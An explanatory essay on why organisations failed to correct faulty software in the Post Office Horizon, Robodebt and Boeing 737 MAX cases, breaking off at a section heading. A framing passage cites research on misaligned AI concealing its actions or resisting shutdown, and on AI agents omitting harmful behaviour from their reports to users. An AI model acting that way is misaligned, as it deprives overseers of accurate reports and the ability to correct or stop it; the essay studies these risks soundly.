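# Why Institutions Fail to Correct Faulty Software: Horizon, Robodebt, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Case of AI

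## How a software fault gets corrected, and where correction can stop

When software is faulty, somebody usually notices and complains, and an engineer repairs it. Sometimes, though, the organisation running the software leaves the fault in place for years, or until people die because of it. Three such cases are unusually well documented because official investigators later examined the paperwork: the Horizon accounting system at the UK Post Office, the Australian welfare debt scheme that became known as Robodebt, and MCAS, flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

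The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. The system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, recorded each branch's business and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. It sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run branches under contract, liable for these shortfalls, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them for theft, false accounting or fraud. In the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that many thousands had been wrongly held responsible for losses that never happened. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that, by his count, more than 13 people may have killed themselves.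 Every Post Office branch still uses a version of Horizon.

Robodebt began as a pilot in April 2015 and ran until November 2019. Commissioner Catherine Holmes described how it worked in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). A computer compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system used income averaging, which in its simplest form means dividing a year's income by 26 and treating the result as what the person earned each fortnight. The government then demanded money based on that figure. An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

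MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. The MAX entered passenger service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. The dates and figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the US House Transportation Committee wrote after an 18-month investigation.

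### Non-adversarial failure

None of these systems had goals. Horizon had no goal of convicting subpostmasters, and MCAS would have stayed off if Boeing had switched it off. Their failures were non-adversarial, meaning that the system that caused the harm did not aim to cause it and did nothing to stop people from correcting it.

Under this definition, whether a failure is non-adversarial depends only on the software, though the people around these systems often fought hard. Williams describes Post Office litigation that was "extremely hard fought", and Holmes found dishonesty and collusion among those who kept Robodebt's lack of a legal basis hidden.

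Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical work). They sort the ways AI could do harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes have no adversary. The paper's example is an AI agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented the harm.

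The faults in Horizon, Robodebt and MCAS probably each began as a mistake and lasted for structural reasons. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs, so the term doesn't cover the whole of Robodebt, which raised debts for more than four years. This reading is an inference from their definitions, though they do say that the categories overlap.

Such cases are relevant to arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, though much of the worry there is about systems that would resist correction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a misaligned system might conceal what it had done, or resist shutdown so that it could keep pursuing its goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), contrasts such a system with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage may be terrible but is passive. The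 damage from an AI system with no goals of its own to protect is also passive, so its errors look correctable. Shah and colleagues reason this way about mistakes. They argue that without an adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can cut the risk drastically, and they leave mistakes out of their paper's scope. They mean harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole, which none of the three cases comes near, so the cases cannot refute their argument. But the cases can test a smaller assumption that readers could easily add to it, that people will correct a fault if they are able to. If this assumption fails even for accounting software, that is relevant to the claim that people will get few chances, perhaps one, to correct a serious mistake with advanced AI. This link is an inference, and a reader may reasonably think accounting software is too unlike AI for the comparison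 to show much.

### Three kinds of fault

Horizon had bugs, which are mismatches between what a program does and what its makers meant it to do. In principle, an engineer can find a bug by checking the program against its specification. But a subpostmaster sees only a discrepancy between the total and the cash in the drawer, which carelessness or theft would also produce.

Robodebt's software averaged people's income, as the department intended, but Australia's Social Security Act 1991 tied benefits to what a person actually earned in each fortnight. After averaging, someone who worked for six months and then claimed benefits for the next six appeared to have worked all year at half pay, including while claiming benefits. Checking the code against its specification would not have revealed this fault, because the specification itself was wrong. A lawyer could find it by reading the Act, and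 in late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

MCAS was faulty because its designers relied on a sensor that could fail and assumed that pilots would respond correctly and in time if the software wrongly pushed the nose down. A test based on the same assumptions would pass such a design. Both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee staff took this as a reason to change the rules, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in under five months. MCAS worked as specified only in the narrow sense that it responded to a false reading in the way its design allowed. The staff also concluded that it did not meet Boeing's own design requirements.

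A system can have more than one kind of fault. Robodebt's online platform had many ordinary bugs when it went live in 2016. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission, it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing these bugs would not have made the scheme lawful. A new version therefore doesn't prove that an organisation has dealt with a problem. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the welfare system, lists four successive names for the programme up to late 2019, and averaging continued through the changes. Fujitsu replaced the first Horizon in 2010 with a version that also produced false shortfalls. A third version followed in 2017, and Williams has said that his early assumption that it was far more robust "may no longer be wholly justified".

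### The steps of correction

Whatever the kind of fault, correcting it takes roughly the same acts, and people have to perform each of them:

1. Someone notices that the system's output is wrong.
2. That person reports it to somebody who might act.
3. Someone brings separate reports together, so that a common cause becomes visible. This is aggregation.
4. Someone with the authority to act accepts the finding.
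5. That person, or the organisation under orders from a court or a regulator, stops the system or repairs it.
6. Redress follows for the people it harmed.

Actual events don't always follow these steps neatly. A court may accept the fault when the organisation refuses to, and reports may keep arriving long after somebody has put the first batch together. Still, the list helps identify the step at which correction stopped in each case.

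In all three cases people noticed the fault, so correction stopped at a later step. Some Fujitsu employees had found before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses, and subpostmasters started complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The lawyers warned about averaging before Robodebt's first pilot. A Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to react to an MCAS fault in a test, and the result counted as "catastrophic". Faults may be harder to notice in newer systems. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, behaved harmfully without any hostile influence from users, outsiders or the model itself. The agents left half of that behaviour out of their reports to the user.

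Reporting needs a channel, and an organisation can close one for reasons that have little to do with hiding a fault. The staff who set up Robodebt deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters because the savings depended on people responding online. Aggregation needs someone who can see more than one complaint. A shortfall in one branch can easily be explained as theft by the subpostmaster. That explanation becomes less believable as shortfalls appear in hundreds of branches, but only to someone who knows about them. Subpostmasters had no organisation of their own for this purpose until they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009, ten years after Horizon's rollout. By 2016 it had about 555 claimants, which Williams says was enough to justify an order allowing them to sue as a group.

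An organisation can know about a fault without accepting it. Williams is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Outside bodies exist partly to accept what an organisation will not, but they can fail too. Holmes named four in Australia that did not effectively hinder Robodebt: the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, the Information Commissioner's office and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions. Publicity did not bring a quick correction either. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, almost three years before the government gave up averaging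 as the sole basis for debts.

Some systems are also harder to stop than others. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. The Post Office could hardly close every branch while engineers rebuilt its accounts, and it never switched Horizon off. The urgent correction there was to stop treating Horizon's figures as proof against people.

Many of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address particular steps in correcting a fault, although Holmes did not group them that way. She recommended opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts, who might notice what officials missed, and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems. She also recommended that tribunal rulings raising significant legal questions reach senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish important first-instance decisions on social security, which would help people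 who know of only one ruling learn about others. Officials who receive draft legal advice should, she wrote, have it finalised within three months or record why they did not. She cautioned that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

### Correction and redress

Correction means stopping or repairing the faulty system. Redress is the compensation, quashed convictions or cancelled debts that people receive after somebody has admitted the fault. People easily confuse the two because news coverage of a scandal often peaks when the money arrives, which may be years after the fault.

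The Australian government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, but compensation took far longer. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved a settlement that included A$475 million for about 125,000 people, as reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This added to an earlier A$112 million agreement, reached before the Royal Commission had uncovered what officials knew. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, while the budget package containing it was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

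These sums give some indication of how much harm a late correction leaves behind, but very little of how well an organisation corrects its systems. Compensation also cannot repair every harm. Families of the 346 people who died on the two 737 MAX flights could claim it, but only a correction before take-off could have helped the passengers themselves.

Redress over Horizon is still under way, although the High Court accepted the subpostmasters' main contentions in 2019. By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in total, and 87 per cent of the claims received had been settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. People with wrongful convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply. Williams recommended including subpostmasters' relatives in the redress,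 and a separate scheme for them should begin processing claims in early 2027.

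## Horizon: the accounting faults and who knew of them

Before subpostmasters could claim redress over Horizon, someone had to prove that the software could show losses that had never happened. That took a group lawsuit against the Post Office and a trial about the software, which ended in December 2019 with the High Court's judgment in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). Mr Justice Fraser put most of the engineering detail in a separate document, *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019), which is the best source on what Horizon did in a branch and why the person behind the counter could rarely tell that it had gone wrong.

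### How a wrong figure became a debt

Horizon was both the till and the accounting system. If a customer bought stamps, paid a gas bill and renewed their car tax, the subpostmaster or an assistant entered all three at the counter and took one payment. Horizon kept a running record of the cash and stock that the branch should hold.

At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If they matched, the branch could "roll over" into the next period. If the count came up short, the subpostmaster had to "make good", which meant paying the difference immediately, or "settle centrally", which meant asking the Post Office for time to pay. They owed the money either way, and the branch could not roll over until they chose one. Post Office auditors could also check a branch at any time, and the subpostmaster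 could be suspended over what they found.

An invented example shows how a fault entered this process. A branch starts with £5,000, takes in £3,000 and pays out £4,000, so it should hold £4,000. If Horizon counts a £1,000 receipt twice, it expects £5,000. The subpostmaster correctly counts £4,000 and owes the Post Office £1,000.

Once somebody at the centre had found such an error, the Post Office could reverse it by sending the branch a "transaction correction", which the subpostmaster accepted on the terminal. Dr Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, called an effect on a branch's accounts "transient" if a transaction correction eventually put it right. The term is reasonable for the Post Office's books but less so for the branch, where the subpostmaster might already have had to find the money to keep trading.

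### The case for trusting the accounts

The Post Office had some reason to be confident in Horizon. Accounting is one of the oldest uses of computers in business, and Horizon's arithmetic was mostly addition and subtraction. Worden explained that double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction twice, so that the two entries cancel out. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash rises by £8.40 and its stock falls by the same amount. If one entry is wrong, the accounts don't balance, and a bookkeeper can see this from the accounts alone. Horizon's designers also intended it to record each customer's purchases completely or not at all, so that a crash could not leave half a sale in the accounts.

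There was an exception for transactions in which another organisation's computer had already done something irreversible. If a failure followed, Horizon took the user through a few recovery steps. Worden thought that users might make mistakes in these unfamiliar steps, and that the Post Office would often catch the mistakes later. Fraser objected that Worden blamed the user without considering whether the software was at fault. He later found faults in the recovery process itself, with effects from 2010 to 2018.

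Worden also argued that a software fault would affect so many branches, so often, that the Post Office would notice the many transaction corrections and tell Fujitsu to fix it. If this were right, the absence of so many corrections would be good evidence that the software worked. Fraser rejected this argument as supposition. Fujitsu's own records showed that many faults occurred only under an exact combination of circumstances, including how fast the user was working, and that some faults had stayed in the system for years. Faults that occur only under such specific conditions produce only scattered complaints.

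### Three bugs the Post Office acknowledged

The Callendar Square bug is named after a branch in Falkirk that reported it in 2005. The first version of Horizon kept a branch's data on the branch's own terminals. Riposte, a program from another company, copied the data between the counters and to data centres in Bootle and Wigan. Larger branches divided their cash and stock into "stock units", and staff moved cash from one unit to another. Sometimes Riposte failed to release a lock on the data and stopped copying. The counters' data then no longer matched, and Horizon could record the same cash arriving in a stock unit twice, so that its accounts included money that did not exist.

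Fujitsu's staff knew about the problem. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu employee, wrote in an email that it "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". The Post Office told the court, apparently as a point in its favour, that Fujitsu had been finding and resolving the effects of the Riposte problem long before the Falkirk report. Fraser accepted that Fujitsu had known for a long time, but noted that, as far as he could tell, nobody had told any subpostmaster. The Post Office also said that the bug stopped having effects in 2006, but Fraser found that the effects lasted from 2000 until 2010, when Horizon Online, the second version, removed Riposte. He relied partly on Worden, who had described symptoms "over this whole period".

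Horizon Online had a bug of its own within months, the receipts and payments mismatch. It occurred when a subpostmaster did the following:

1. They counted the cash and stock and found a discrepancy.
2. They previewed or printed a trial balance, returned to the rollover screen and pressed the rollover button.
3. Horizon offered to move the discrepancy into a holding account, the local suspense account, or to cancel. They cancelled.
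4. They then rolled over to the new period without leaving the session.

The discrepancy disappeared from the counter but remained in the central copy of the branch's accounts. The Post Office called this an unusual sequence of events. Fraser disagreed, because someone with an unexplained discrepancy might well decide to cancel. Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu reported on 29 September 2010 that users who did not check their final report carefully might never know about the problem, since no explicit message appeared.

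The bug affected about 60 branches, mostly between August and October 2010. One subpostmaster rang on 13 September about a discrepancy of £109. By 14 October Fujitsu had written and tested a repair and passed it on for installation in live branches. The Post Office sent transaction corrections to the affected branches, except for one whose accounts Fujitsu corrected itself. So an engineer could find and repair a Horizon bug in about a month, but there was no public admission that Horizon had such bugs. As far as Fraser knew, the Post Office first accepted that this one existed in a letter of 28 July 2016, which its lawyers sent in answer to the group claim. That was almost six years after the repair, and a subpostmaster disputing a different shortfall in those years could have used the information.

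The suspense account bug arose from a change to Horizon's archiving rules in July 2011. The change left some old records in a table that the software used to print each branch's trading statement. The records belonged to stock units that branches had deleted at the end of 2010. Trading periods repeat every year, so a year later Horizon picked up the old figures and used them again. Jenkins counted 14 affected branches in 2013. Worden told the court that a failure of communication between the Post Office and Fujitsu had delayed the correction, and that the bug did limited damage because it could appear only once a year in any branch. A bug that appears so rarely is also hard to recognise, because a subpostmaster must wait a year to see it again.

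Horizon kept a full audit trail of what happened at the counter, and Jenkins wrote that the trail was still accurate despite this bug. The Post Office argued at trial that management data, such as the records in a system called Credence, was sufficient to work out what had happened in a branch, while the claimants insisted on the audit trail. Fraser found that Credence would have been wrong in this case.

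The Post Office acknowledged all three of these bugs in its letter of July 2016. A technical report published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) lists others that the Post Office did not acknowledge, including the Dalmellington bug, which affected Horizon Online from 2010 to 2015.

### How many bugs the judge found

The two sides' experts had compiled a table of 29 alleged bugs. They agreed there was strong evidence that at least 12 of them, and possibly all 29, had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The lower number came from Worden, the expert for the Post Office, which relied on those accounts.

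Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) finds a bug, error or defect under every entry in the table. The table has 29 entries, and people often quote that figure as the number of Horizon's bugs, but one entry covered more than one fault. Fraser marked five entries as having no effect on branch accounts and treated two more as relevant only to a different question. The remaining 22 bore on whether Horizon could produce false shortfalls.

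Fifteen of the bugs on the list affected only the first Horizon, twelve affected only Horizon Online, and two affected both. Nine of the twelve had effects in 2010, the year Horizon Online arrived. The counts show that the new version introduced many new faults, but not which version was more reliable, because they leave out how often each bug occurred and how much money it affected.

*Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), a Post Office document based on the draft judgment, describes the judge as "highly critical" of the earlier versions of Horizon. It is useful evidence because its writer had no reason to exaggerate the defeat. The one positive finding was that the third version, then in use, was "relatively robust", and the Post Office lost on virtually every other point. Williams has since come to doubt even that finding, based on evidence from Fujitsu and from subpostmasters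 who use the current version.

### Fujitsu's records and its access to branch accounts

Two kinds of Fujitsu record became central to the trial. A PEAK recorded one incident, and support staff updated it as they investigated. A KEL, or Known Error Log, described a recurring problem so that staff would recognise it next time. Together, these records documented the faults' effects on subpostmasters as they happened. One KEL about replacing faulty counter equipment dates from 2002 and notes cases up to 2009.

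Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, examined these records in detail. Worden made what he called a "high level" analysis, and the Post Office brought little detailed evidence about the records' contents. Fraser wrote that its lawyers therefore could not answer Coyne with comparable expert evidence, and they relied heavily on written argument instead.

The records are evidence that Fujitsu aggregated fault reports, but only internally. A support engineer could look up a KEL and see that a branch's problem was already known, but the subpostmaster on the telephone could not.

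Fujitsu could also change what a branch's accounts contained. Fraser's appendix sets out four sources of the transactions in them:

| Source | Where it came from | What the subpostmaster did |
|---|---|---|
| Counter entry | The subpostmaster or an assistant | Entered it |
| Transaction correction | The Post Office | Accepted it on the terminal |
| Transaction acknowledgement | Usually an outside system, such as the National Lottery's | Accepted it, with no option to reject |
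| Inserted transaction | Fujitsu | Nothing; Fujitsu did not need their acceptance |

Fujitsu might insert a transaction for a good reason, such as balancing a discrepancy, as it did for one branch in the receipts and payments case. Nothing in the appendix's account of that case suggests that the insertion cost the subpostmaster anything. Fujitsu's ability to insert transactions does not by itself show that its staff caused shortfalls by doing so.

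Remote access mattered because, when the Post Office held subpostmasters liable or prosecuted them, it treated Horizon's figures as a record of what they and their staff had done. If someone at Fujitsu could add a transaction without the subpostmaster's acceptance, a shortfall had another possible explanation that nobody in the branch could check. Before the group litigation, the Post Office had publicly denied that anyone could alter a branch's records remotely.

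### The early warnings

Horizon began as a project to pay welfare benefits through post offices using a card. ICL Pathway, which later became part of Fujitsu, won the contract in May 1996. The parties abandoned the card in 1999, with Pathway citing "greater than expected complexity". That July the Post Office and Pathway agreed to use the project to automate branches instead, and rollout began within months. Computer Weekly, an IT trade magazine, reported evidence at the Inquiry that the contract tied payments to levels of rollout. That gave both organisations a reason to keep going, though it doesn't prove that anyone hid a fault for money.

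Fraser did not think that Horizon's origins showed whether it was a good system, and some old systems with odd histories work well. But Williams found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses or gains. Faults soon appeared in live branches. Fraser's list includes problems with concurrent logins in 1999 and 2000, and with Girobank transactions between May and September 2000. By 1 November 2000 a subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, was exchanging letters about her shortfalls.

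Outsiders began to connect such complaints much later. In 2009, Computer Weekly reported subpostmasters' problems with Horizon, and the subpostmasters formed their own alliance. By then, Fujitsu's logs went back almost a decade.

The Post Office was also worried that year about the cost of the system. A presentation of December 2009 described Horizon as "wrapped up in 'barbed wire'", which made changes difficult and expensive. According to the presentation, the Post Office and its suppliers had bolted on new products over the years, each time undoing the wire and then wrapping everything up again. Fraser thought this an apt description. Horizon had some 19,842 software release notes over its life, and one entry on his list consists of faults that earlier repairs had introduced. This suggests why an organisation might prefer to correct individual accounts quietly rather than reopen the question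 of whether the system worked, though it does not excuse telling subpostmasters that the figures were right.

### What the Inquiry has concluded about knowledge

Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, mainly covers the harm to subpostmasters and their redress. Its introduction also contains findings on who knew of the faults, and these are worded differently for the two main versions of Horizon.

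Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known of the errors in the first version of Horizon, so some of them may have been merely negligent. For Horizon Online, he is satisfied that a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that it sometimes showed losses and gains that were not real. He doesn't say in that sentence how senior they were.

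The difference matters because the Post Office was still prosecuting people on Horizon evidence until 2013, three years after Horizon Online began. The people who knew of the faults may not have been the people who prosecuted, since knowledge within an organisation doesn't always reach those who need it. Volume 1 leaves open whether that happened innocently, negligently or by design.

Williams attributes "wholly unacceptable behaviour" to a number of people employed by or associated with the Post Office and Fujitsu, and to both organisations. He adds that the phrase doesn't necessarily mean that anyone committed a crime or would lose a civil case, since the law on public inquiries forbids him to decide either. He promises that a later volume will set out the evidence and reasoning behind his findings on who knew of the faults.

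He can draw on evidence from 298 witnesses, heard over 226 days. The Inquiry's subjects include what senior executives at both companies knew and when. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* said in July 2025 that his conclusions on fault would come within months. A year later, the Inquiry's website still showed Volume 1 as the only published part of the final report. In a separate investigation, police had interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution by May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

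## Horizon: how the Post Office kept complainants apart and defended the system

Subpostmasters could not read Fujitsu's error logs, so they had few ways to check whether Horizon had caused an unexplained shortfall. The best was to find out whether other branches had the same trouble. The Post Office made this difficult in several ways, some of which were ordinary commercial practice and could have kept subpostmasters apart without anyone planning it.

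### Helplines and contracts

Many former subpostmasters have said that when they rang the Horizon helpline, staff told them nobody else was having the problem. They were recalling calls made years earlier, and the staff who answered may have believed what they said. People further up the support chain knew of faults at other branches. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, rang several times as his losses grew in early 2004. In *Post Office Ltd v Castleton*, Judge Havery (2007) explained that a helpdesk logged such calls and could pass those it did not resolve to Fujitsu's System Support Centre. Anne Chambers, who worked there, examined Castleton's case and found no evidence of any problem with Horizon.

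At the trial in December 2006, Castleton asked Chambers about complaints from another branch without naming it. She immediately recognised it as Callendar Square and agreed that an error in Horizon had caused the trouble there, though she saw no sign of it in Bridlington. Ten months earlier she had written that the same problem affected a number of sites most weeks. Havery's account of her evidence doesn't mention this.

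Under his contract, Castleton was responsible for losses caused by his own negligence, carelessness or error, and for every loss his assistants caused. He had to make them good without delay, even if they came to light after he had left. This wording does not cover a loss that existed only in Horizon's records. But Havery held that Castleton had to prove the account wrong because he had signed it. Havery relied on a rule from an 1825 case that an agent who gives his principal an account is bound by it unless he can show that he made a mistake.

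Subpostmasters had to submit accounts to keep trading, so the routine that kept a branch open also produced the Post Office's best evidence. And a debt under a contract is a private matter. Someone who quietly covered a shortfall from savings, as Castleton said he had done with an early one of about £1,100, left nothing for the next subpostmaster to find. (Havery was not convinced that Castleton had paid it.)

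### Prosecutions, pleas and settlements

The police and the Crown Prosecution Service deal with most thefts in England and Wales, but the Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own subpostmasters. The organisation that claimed to have lost the money therefore also decided whom to charge, and it could get information about the software that defendants could not. Each court dealt with one defendant and one branch. As the only party to all of these prosecutions, the Post Office was best placed to notice how many defendants blamed the computer.

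The Post Office doesn't seem to have followed this up. A 2013 report for its general counsel found that its investigators had not looked into such claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and that's what they became*.

Several former defendants, among them Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in South Warnborough, Hampshire, have said the Post Office offered to drop a charge of theft if they admitted false accounting and did not blame Horizon. A defendant who feared prison had good reason to accept, and the court then received a guilty plea without hearing any dispute about the software.

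Civil settlements could have a similar effect. In 2004 the Post Office settled on confidential terms with a subpostmaster from Cleveleys, Lancashire, after Jason Coyne, a computer expert in her case, had criticised Horizon. Coyne later examined Fujitsu's records for the 2019 group trial.

### Post Office v Castleton

Castleton refused to pay, and the Post Office sued him. He represented himself at a six-day trial and tried to introduce evidence of other subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon. Judge Havery accepted that there had been a few, but refused to hear the facts behind them because that would have meant "a trial within a trial". Judges often limit a case to the dispute in front of them, but the ruling meant that the court would not consider the complaints together either.

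Castleton accepted that the entries made at his counter were correct, and nobody disputed the arithmetic. Havery considered the system's logic sound too, so he thought it "inescapable" that the shortfall of £22,963.34 was real. This argument fails if Horizon can lose or duplicate an entry after someone has made it, as it had at Callendar Square. Havery also relied on a Post Office auditor who counted the branch's cash and stock and found it £25,758.75 short. Even if she counted perfectly, the shortage was the difference between her count and the amount expected from the accounts, and that amount came from Horizon.

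Some evidence did favour the Post Office. Three temporary subpostmasters ran the branch after Castleton, and none reported a large unexplained discrepancy. The Post Office now says it has repeatedly offered to have the judgment set aside by consent.

The claim was for £25,858.95, but the costs were far larger. Castleton had turned down a settlement offer, and English courts penalise a party who does this and then does no better at trial. *Personal Attendance Note of Stephen Dilley from Hearing of Judgment* (Dilley, 2007), by the Post Office's solicitor, records the dispute over costs and the judge's order. The Post Office's barrister put the likely costs at more than £200,000. Castleton objected that he had received most of the paperwork only in June 2006, too late to mediate. Havery ordered him to pay the costs, on a scale that favoured the Post Office from 26 January 2006, with £50,000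 due within 28 days. *Lee Castleton v Post Office Ltd & Anor* (Trower, 2026), a High Court judgment in a claim that Castleton later brought, puts the debt at £309,807. A bankruptcy order followed in May 2007, and a court annulled it only in January 2023, after his creditors had been paid in full.

The Post Office can hardly have expected to profit from suing Castleton. At the Inquiry, Flora Page, a barrister for subpostmasters, read from a document in which the stated aim was "not to make a net financial recovery but to defend the Horizon System" and to deter others from making similar allegations. The journalist Nick Wallis, who reported this in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office v Castleton*, took the decision to sue in the High Court as a sign of the same intention. The choice of court is weak evidence, though, because according to Dilley's note a county court had transferred the case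 to London of its own accord.

Dilley denied to the Inquiry that the aim was to make an example of Castleton. According to the legal news site RollOnFriday, he thought the aim was more to show that the Post Office would defend Horizon. The Inquiry's barrister suggested that these were much the same thing, and to another subpostmaster with a shortfall they probably were.

The Post Office's lawyers saw at once that the judgment could help in later cases. Kagan (2007), in *Email from Gareth Kagan on behalf of Stephen Dilley to Mandy Talbot*, told the Post Office that it could use the judgment "as a precedent" when others raised similar allegations. One judge's finding of fact about one branch doesn't bind the next court, but few subpostmasters could have afforded to test that. Richard Morgan, the barrister, suggested that subpostmasters should certify their monthly accounts electronically, so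 that the Post Office could win later cases without a full trial. In written advice included in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Series of documents and emails following Post Office Limited v Castleton*, he also recommended requiring a final account from anyone the Post Office suspended, so that it could rely on "the reversal of the burden of proof".

### The presumption that the computer was right

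Castleton had to disprove his accounts because he had signed them. Defendants in criminal cases faced a separate rule, under which a court presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the rule's history.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document in a criminal case to show that there was no reasonable ground to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document's contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999. From 2000 the courts instead presumed that computers were working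 properly. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was not.

*Evidence from computers*, by the barrister Stephen Mason, recounts that the Law Commission thought section 69 served no useful purpose and that repealing it would not burden defendants too heavily. Mason thinks repeal reversed the burden of proof in practice. Paul Marshall, who has represented Castleton, argues that the Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and that most come from what the operator typed. Several Horizon bugs gave the user no warning.

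The presumption was hard to rebut because defendants had to show that Horizon might be faulty using records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu held. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

The Post Office had argued for the change in the law. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* describes a letter that the Post Office sent to the Law Commission in 1995, a year before Pathway won the Horizon contract. The letter therefore cannot have been meant to protect Horizon, but as a prosecutor the Post Office already had an interest in easier rules on computer evidence.

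It is less clear how much the presumption itself explains. The Ministry of Justice press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and makes the fair point that no rule about computers can stop someone misleading a court. The old rule might also have achieved less than its supporters hope, because the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu employee to vouch for Horizon, as it did against Castleton. Still, under the presumption a prosecutor need not ask the supplier about faults, whereas one who has to prove that the software works must at least ask, and the defence can then challenge the answer.

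In January 2025 the ministry invited views on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including Horizon's accounts, fraud-detection programs and AI, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The ministry worried that having to prove that every device had worked could slow cases down. Probable Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date, because police and prosecutors now use AI systems whose outputs are inherently uncertain. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", and the presumption was still the law.

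### Second Sight and the Clarke advice

Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office launched a review of Horizon in June 2012 by Second Sight, an outside firm of forensic investigators. The firm raised concerns in its interim report of July 2013, though it had found no system-wide fault. The Post Office then opened a mediation scheme, and 150 subpostmasters had applied by November. This was the first time the Post Office had agreed to bring their complaints together, but the scheme still treated each as a separate dispute.

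MPs withdrew their support in December 2014, and one accused the Post Office of acting "duplicitously". The following March the Post Office closed the scheme's working group a day before a potentially damaging report, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It also dismissed Second Sight. Computer Weekly says the Post Office's general counsel, Jane MacLeod, sent the magazine a threatening letter while it was investigating the story. In April the magazine reported the claim that the Post Office had taken legal action without first investigating the shortfalls.

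In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, had already warned it about Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had reported on the receipts and payments bug. Jenkins had given evidence for the prosecution about Horizon's reliability without mentioning bugs he knew of, and Clarke advised the Post Office not to use him as an expert witness again. Jenkins later told the Inquiry that he had not understood an expert witness's duties.

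Prosecutions on Horizon evidence stopped at about this time. This partly corrected the problem, since no new defendants would face Jenkins's evidence. But Clarke's advice was also relevant to people the Post Office had already prosecuted, and their lawyers did not see it until 2020. The Post Office had Clarke's firm review past cases, so the lawyers who had brought many of the prosecutions decided what to disclose.

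### What brought the complaints together

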